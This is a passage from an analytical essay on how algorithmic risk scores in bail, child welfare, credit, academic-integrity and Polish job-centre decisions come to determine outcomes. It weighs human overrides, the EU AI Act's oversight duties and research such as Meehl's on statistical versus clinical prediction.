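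Some defendants never get a score, because Virginia's instrument requires an interview in jail. Pretrial officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff avoided the work of arranging interviews by falsely reporting that defendants had declined them. Judges may then take the missing score as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate.

Fear of blame was a common reason for overriding a recommendation to release. One officer always opposed bond for people charged with rape, preferring to "let the judge override me" so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency for a later crime. Two layers of review are therefore less protective than they appear, because the officer leaves the risk of releasing someone to the judge, who may want a recommendation to release before taking that risk.

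Others were trying to protect the defendant. One officer thought that a homeless person who used heroin every day would be safer in jail, and the score did not measure the risk of an overdose. Her concern was reasonable, but bail is meant to bring people back to court and protect the public, so by overriding the score she replaced the purpose of the decision as well as the prediction.

Riley classifies overrides by whether a rule governs them, whether they leave a record, who can see them and whether they break an explicit rule. A formal override in Virginia leaves a signed explanation that a defence lawyer can answer, whereas an altered answer about employment may leave no record. A cap on formal overrides can therefore push officers towards the methods that are hardest to check. The cap also need not match how often the instrument is wrong. Allegheny's call workers declined to investigate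 about a third of the reports labelled mandatory, a rate more than twice Virginia's limit.

Officers in Kentucky have fewer opportunities to alter a score because state-run call centres calculate it without an interview, but they still write reports on defendants' finances, conduct and history that can influence the judge. Riley's interviews show that hidden overrides happen, but not how common they are or whether they increase detention overall.

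### The dispute over human oversight

Green (2022) argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. If reviewers cannot do what the policy expects, their presence makes a flawed tool seem legitimate and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. The Polish scheme fits this description well, because the government could say that clerks made the final decision, while clerks could tell people that their profile ruled out the help they wanted.

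Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human review works. It could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval.

The Allegheny results are the best evidence against the claim that reviewers can't correct a tool, but they don't undermine Green's demand for evidence. The county learned how its workers handled wrong scores only because the software failed after launch. Green's proposal would have required the county to find out beforehand. It could have inserted known errors into old reports and counted how many the workers caught, without putting any family at risk. This test would be imperfect because people may treat hypothetical calls differently from real ones, as De-Arteaga and colleagues warn.

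The Polish case shows why both stages of Green's proposal are necessary. Parliament approved profiling in 2014, and the questionnaire had been tested on almost 6,000 people at 24 job centres. But testing the questions doesn't show whether clerks will correct a wrong profile when they are busy and worried about how their supervisors will react.

Defenders of human review increasingly attach conditions to it. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists several, including that the person operating the system should have the necessary expertise. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous, rigorous checks on whether human control is effective, because ineffective oversight could leave people worse off.

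The order in which reviewers receive information may also matter. In the county studied in *Better Together?*, call workers heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, so they could form their own view first. The investigators who visited families never saw the score, and their findings could therefore serve as a more independent check on it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,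 training, authority and support.

These duties require more than a person's involvement, which companies could try to demonstrate under Article 22 of the GDPR with a token signature. A clerk who has the power to override the system but no time to use it arguably lacks the necessary support. But neither article specifies how many errors reviewers should catch or requires organisations to publish how often reviewers override the system. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on Article 14 to give organisations practical help in judging when a person's involvement is meaningful.

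The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 might not cover a scheme like Poland's. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, and a questionnaire with fixed points for each answer may be software of that kind. It would still affect an unemployed person in the same way as a more sophisticated model, and the clerk would have the same reasons for not overriding it.

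## Why some scores became decisions and others did not

Polish clerks and Allegheny's call workers were both formally allowed to override the score. The clerks almost never changed a computed profile, while the call workers declined about a third of the investigations that their tool labelled mandatory.

| Case | What the maker or operator said | Who set the cutoff or recommendation | Who decided | How closely decisions followed | Recourse |
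|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity bands, India | A high score is not automatically plagiarism | National regulator | University panels | Unknown for panels; Hyderabad accepts no thesis above 10% | Hearing and appeal, but not against a limit on submission |
| AI-writing score, Adelphi | Not the sole basis for a penalty | No rule; a professor acted on 100% | Integrity office | The office adopted the professor's finding | Appeal to the same official, then a court |
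| AI-writing score, Australian Catholic University | Not the sole basis for a penalty | No known cutoff | Integrity officers | Regularly relied on the score alone, according to documents the ABC obtained | Reply to investigators |
| AI-writing score, NeurIPS | Chance that each passage contains AI text | Track chairs | Track chairs | 178 papers rejected under fixed conditions | None for those; 123 other papers could prove compliance |
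| Credit score, US mortgages | Ranks borrowers by risk over two years | Freddie Mac, then Fannie Mae | Lenders | Low-documentation loans roughly doubled at 620 | Reasons for refusal; correction of data |
| SCHUFA score, Germany | Information only; customers decide | Banks | Banks | Poor scores led to refusal "in almost all cases" | Explanation and human review if the score was decisive |
| Bail score, Kentucky | A risk level | Legislature | Judges | Lenient decisions rose about 15 points; judges still departed in roughly half of cases | A judge's override |
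| COMPAS, Wisconsin | Not meant to decide on prison | None in *Loomis* | Sentencing judge | The judge cited it but said it changed nothing | Correction of facts, not of the formula; appeal |
| PSA, Dane County | Risk of missed court and new arrest | Local framework | Hearing officials | 75.5% matched with the score shown, 69.9% with it withheld | Argument at the hearing |
| Child welfare score, Allegheny | Risk of removal from home or another report | County | Call workers | Workers investigated 66% of "mandatory" reports | Exception approved by a supervisor |
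| Job-centre profile, Poland | Advice to the clerk | Government | Clerks | Clerks changed just under 1% | None |

The cases can't be ranked by how closely decisions followed the scores, because the figures for each case measure different things. How the makers described their scores explains little of the difference between cases. Nearly all the makers said the score was not a verdict, including SCHUFA and the Polish government, whose scores were among those that officials followed most closely.

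### Inferences without their evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), March and Simon described "uncertainty absorption", a common step in office work in which someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. The recipient can't easily check the inference, so whoever drew it gains influence over the decision. Some of this is unavoidable, because no organisation could function if everyone reread every file.

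A bank received a SCHUFA score such as 85.96% without the factors or weights behind it, so a loan officer who doubted the number had nothing to examine. The percentage expressed some uncertainty, but it didn't show whether a disputed entry had lowered it. Once the bank filed the applicant under "poor score", even that expression of uncertainty was lost. Allegheny's score compressed just as much information, but call workers could open the records behind it.

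Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that if experts don't say how strong the evidence is, decision-makers have to guess. Some experts stay silent because they feel stating their uncertainty would suggest more precision than they have. But even a maker that is open about uncertainty may still have no control over what its customers pass on. Turnitin published its score's limits, yet the Adelphi professor's report did not include them.

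### Protection for officials

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often adopt numerical rules because outsiders distrust their judgement, not because they find the rules more accurate. He describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The US Army Corps of Engineers standardised its cost-benefit analyses while railways, utilities and rival agencies were attacking its plans. British actuaries in the 19th century had a more secure position and defended their own judgement against calls for fixed rules.

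This theory fits the Polish job centres well, because clerks feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a profile. India's penalty bands apply the same logic to whole institutions, since the regulator had reason to doubt that universities would punish their own staff.

Judges also use scores to protect themselves, but they can do so without following them. Esthappan found that judges opened most of the observed bail hearings by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, whom Esthappan cites, found that judges were more likely to be harsher than the score recommended after events such as the arrest of a released defendant in an unrelated case for a violent crime.

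The clerks and the judges probably treated scores differently because different choices were safest for them. A Polish clerk was safest accepting the profile, whatever it was. A judge was usually safest requiring money bail or ordering detention, even when the score was low. A recommendation to release could reduce the blame for leniency, as Kentucky's apparently did, but not remove it.

### Cutoffs, offices and buyers

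Albright arranges decision systems on a spectrum from no score, to a score alone, to a score with a recommendation, to a rule that determines the decision. An institution can move along this spectrum without changing the software, so the people who know the model's errors may have no part in choosing the cutoff. For example, Fair Isaac built a score for credit cards and small loans, and Freddie Mac later chose 620 as a threshold for mortgages.

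A recommended number can influence a decision even when it is wrong. Albright describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of sentencing guidelines, the tables that suggest a sentence for each type of case. People sometimes miscalculated the suggested sentence, making it too high or too low. These errors affected the sentences judges imposed even with the characteristics of the case held constant, so the judges were evidently responding to the number itself.

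A recommendation can change the outcome even when officials consider many other facts, which weakens the common defence that a score is only one factor in a decision. Albright reports that researchers found a healthcare algorithm less likely to refer Black patients than equally sick white patients to programmes that aim to improve care. The company replied, perhaps accurately, that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements" used to select patients.

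When many officials contribute to a decision, it also becomes hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. At Adelphi, the professor expected the integrity office to reach its own view, but the office adopted his.

Adding a reviewer can let more errors through if each reviewer relies on the other. Suppose a university wrongly accuses 100 students, and one careful reviewer would catch 80 of the errors, leaving 20 students with a wrongful finding. If the professor instead catches only 40 because an office will look again, and the office catches only 12 of the remaining 60 because a professor has already looked, 48 students end up with a wrongful finding.

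Some scores become decisions because someone later in the process needs a number that means the same thing everywhere. Porter's history of measurement describes the local bushel, which residents could check against a standard at the town hall. It was of little use to distant traders because the next town's bushel was slightly different. Mortgage investors had a similar problem. A fund that buys 5,000 loans can quickly check that every score is at least 620, but it can't easily judge the underwriters' reasons for accepting borrowers with lower scores. A lender selling to the fund therefore has a reason to refuse a borrower with 610, even if its own underwriter thinks the loan is good.

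### Caseload

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that officials with more cases than they can properly consider develop routines to get through them. Bail courts are an example. Court staff told Esthappan that hearings lasted between 30 seconds and 15 minutes, most often five minutes. One judge received the reports as the case was being called, and others worried about defendants who had no lawyer to supply missing facts.

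But a heavy caseload doesn't by itself make a score decisive. Kentucky's judges also decided within minutes, and they often ignored the recommendation. A hurried judge can rely on the criminal charge as easily as on a score. People with heavy caseloads are likely to take shortcuts, and they use the score when it is the quickest one available. The score was more often the quickest shortcut in universities, where a marker could see an AI-writing percentage at once but needed about two hours to analyse an essay properly.

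A score may also be decisive only in part of its range. Judge Williams, one of Esthappan's interviewees, found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, and doubted that those in the middle helped. An average rate of agreement between judges and scores can hide this pattern.

### What kept scores from deciding

The sociologist Angèle Christin studied the gap between how managers expect people to use algorithms and how people actually use them. She observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, then began gathering information on three criminal courts in the United States and one in France, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). She also interviewed reporters, editors, judges, defence lawyers and probation officers.

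The newsrooms had software that showed how many people visited each article and how long they stayed. Managers installed it on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow the figures. Writers in some newsrooms didn't use it, and some writers avoided it on principle. One writer found the statistics "kind of stressful".

Christin found something similar in the courts, where many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores and many court employees doubted the reliability of tools built by for-profit companies. A former prosecutor preferred "to look at actual behaviors". Managers in both fields nevertheless emphasised how modern and data-driven their organisations were. An institution's description of how it uses scores is therefore weak evidence of what its staff do. Staff accounts have limits too, because professionals who resent a tool may understate its influence on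 them.

*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) compares a large urban police department with a midsized criminal court. Staff in both feared that algorithms would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely, and they resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring data. But the police were under more direct pressure to use the tools, while the legal professionals could ignore them without consequences. Brayne and Christin attribute this to differences in hierarchy and managerial oversight. Because they studied only one organisation of each kind, they can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of other differences between police and court work.

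Independent information seems to matter more than professional status. Status can't be the whole explanation, because the Adelphi professor and the NeurIPS chairs also had a good deal of it. A judge can read the criminal record that a bail score summarises, but a professor can't see who wrote an essay at home. Call workers in Allegheny had both the family's records and the caller's account. The Polish clerks interviewed people themselves and still almost never overrode the result, so a reviewer apparently needs both independent information and the freedom to act on it.

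Having more time probably helps officials avoid relying on the score alone, because independent information makes no difference unless they read it. But none of these institutions varied time alone, so its separate effect is unknown. Familiarity with the pretrial officers who prepared the scores may have made judges trust the scores more. Esthappan found more scepticism about the scores in the county where judges hardly knew these officers.

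Public accountability kept judges from treating bail scores as final, but it did not make their decisions more accurate when they departed from the scores. Judges became cautious about releasing people they should have detained, instead of deferring to the score.

Resistance can also make discretion harder to see. Brayne and Christin argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible and therefore less accountable parts of an organisation. The Virginia officers who adjusted answers until the score changed are an example.

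### The case for statistical rules

People who depart from a score may be thinking for themselves but doing it badly. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical ones, for outcomes including success in training, reoffending and recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better. In 2000 Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that statistical methods were often clearly better, while clinicians were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

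A formula gives the same answer to the same facts, but a person's answer may change if they are tired or thinking of yesterday's case. A formula's designers can also fit its weights to thousands of known outcomes, whereas a judge rarely learns what happened to most defendants.

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override a formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But people think they have found such exceptions more often than they really have.

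Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 70 of 100 cases. If a reviewer reverses 20 of the predictions, chosen no better than at random, about 14 correct predictions become wrong and six wrong ones become correct, so the number of correct predictions falls from 70 to 62. The reviewer improves on the formula only if more than half of the reversals are correct, even though only 30% of the formula's predictions are wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that about 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

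*Question Your Algorithms*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that algorithms can make risk forecasts fairer and more transparent as well as more accurate. It also warns of trade-offs. Young Black men are the most likely to suffer from an unfair forecast, but homicide is their leading cause of death, so errors towards leniency can harm them too.

Meehl's comparisons are a serious challenge to anyone who wants to protect people from scores by encouraging overrides, but they concern predictions of outcomes that someone could later observe. They don't show that a formula should choose the cutoff, or that it works where nobody learns the outcome. For example, a university rarely finds out whether a student it punished for plagiarism was innocent.

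### The New York bail estimate

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known estimate of what courts lose by relying on judges. It used records of arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013 to train a model that predicted whether a released defendant would miss court, based on the current charge, criminal record and age. In a simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could have cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by about 42% without more missed dates. "Crime" in the main analysis means missing court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law, although the 42% estimate is often quoted as involving no change in crime. The paper also tested other outcomes, including violent crime.

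The model would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the estimate has the same selective labels problem as the Dane County trial. For its main estimates, the team assigned those people the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. This works only if the jailed defendants weren't more dangerous than the released ones in ways that judges could see but the data didn't record.

The team therefore added a test that needs no guesses about jailed defendants. It relied on some judges being more lenient than others, although they get similar cases. Suppose lenient judges release 80 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 70. The outcomes of the lenient judges' 80 are known. The model picks the ten riskiest of them to jail, and the team counts how many of the remaining 70 missed court. If fewer did so than among the stricter judges' 70, the model chose better whom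 to jail. The model did choose better in the actual test, so it is hard to dismiss the whole result as a product of missing data.

This test is also limited, because it can only show how well the model chooses additional people to jail from among those whom lenient judges released. The 42% reduction requires releasing people whom judges had jailed, so it still depends on the assumption about similar defendants. The researchers found that this assumption would have to be wrong by a large margin before the gains disappeared.

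The simulation also assumes that courts obey the model. Albright notes that comparing people alone with algorithms alone rarely matters for policy, since people usually make the final decision. The Dane County trial found no detectable improvement when officials merely saw a score, but it tested a different score, so it doesn't show that the New York model would fail. To find out how much of the 42% is achievable, a court would have to try that model with a cutoff it was willing to defend.

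### When a fixed rule is defensible

Hardening a score into a decision is an error when the score measures something other than what the decision depends on. Poland's profiles estimated how far someone was from the job market, but job centres needed to know who would benefit from training. Someone far from the job market might gain a lot from help or nothing at all. The AI-writing score has the same fault wherever a rule allows some uses of AI, and so does COMPAS if it determines the length of a sentence, which depends on blame as well as risk. Pruss (2021) argues that using risk algorithms to make sentencing consistent assumes a mechanical procedure could discover the one correct meaning of a law, and so neglects the interpretation that judging requires. The objection is weaker for bail and lending, where the question a judge or lender must answer is much closer to a prediction.

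If the score does measure the right thing, a fixed rule is defensible when the exceptions people make don't improve on it enough to justify the effort of considering them. An institution has to test whether they do by comparing the outcomes of overrides with the score's predictions, as Angelova and colleagues did.

Rules that refuse people are harder to check against outcomes than rules that accept them. A court that releases everyone below a cutoff soon learns how many of them miss their hearings, but a lender that rejects everyone with a credit score below 620 never learns how many would have repaid. A lender's cutoff can therefore stay too high for decades without any evidence that it is wrong. The lender could find out by approving a small random share of the applicants just below the cutoff and tracking their payments.

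An institution that meets these conditions should adopt the cutoff openly. Kentucky did so when it automatically released people arrested for some minor offences. The programme reduced time in detention but increased missed court dates, and people who object to that trade-off know which rule to oppose. By contrast, mortgage lenders in the 1990s treated a credit score of 620 as Freddie Mac's rule, while Freddie Mac said it wasn't one, so an applicant with 619 had nobody to ask about the reason for the cutoff.
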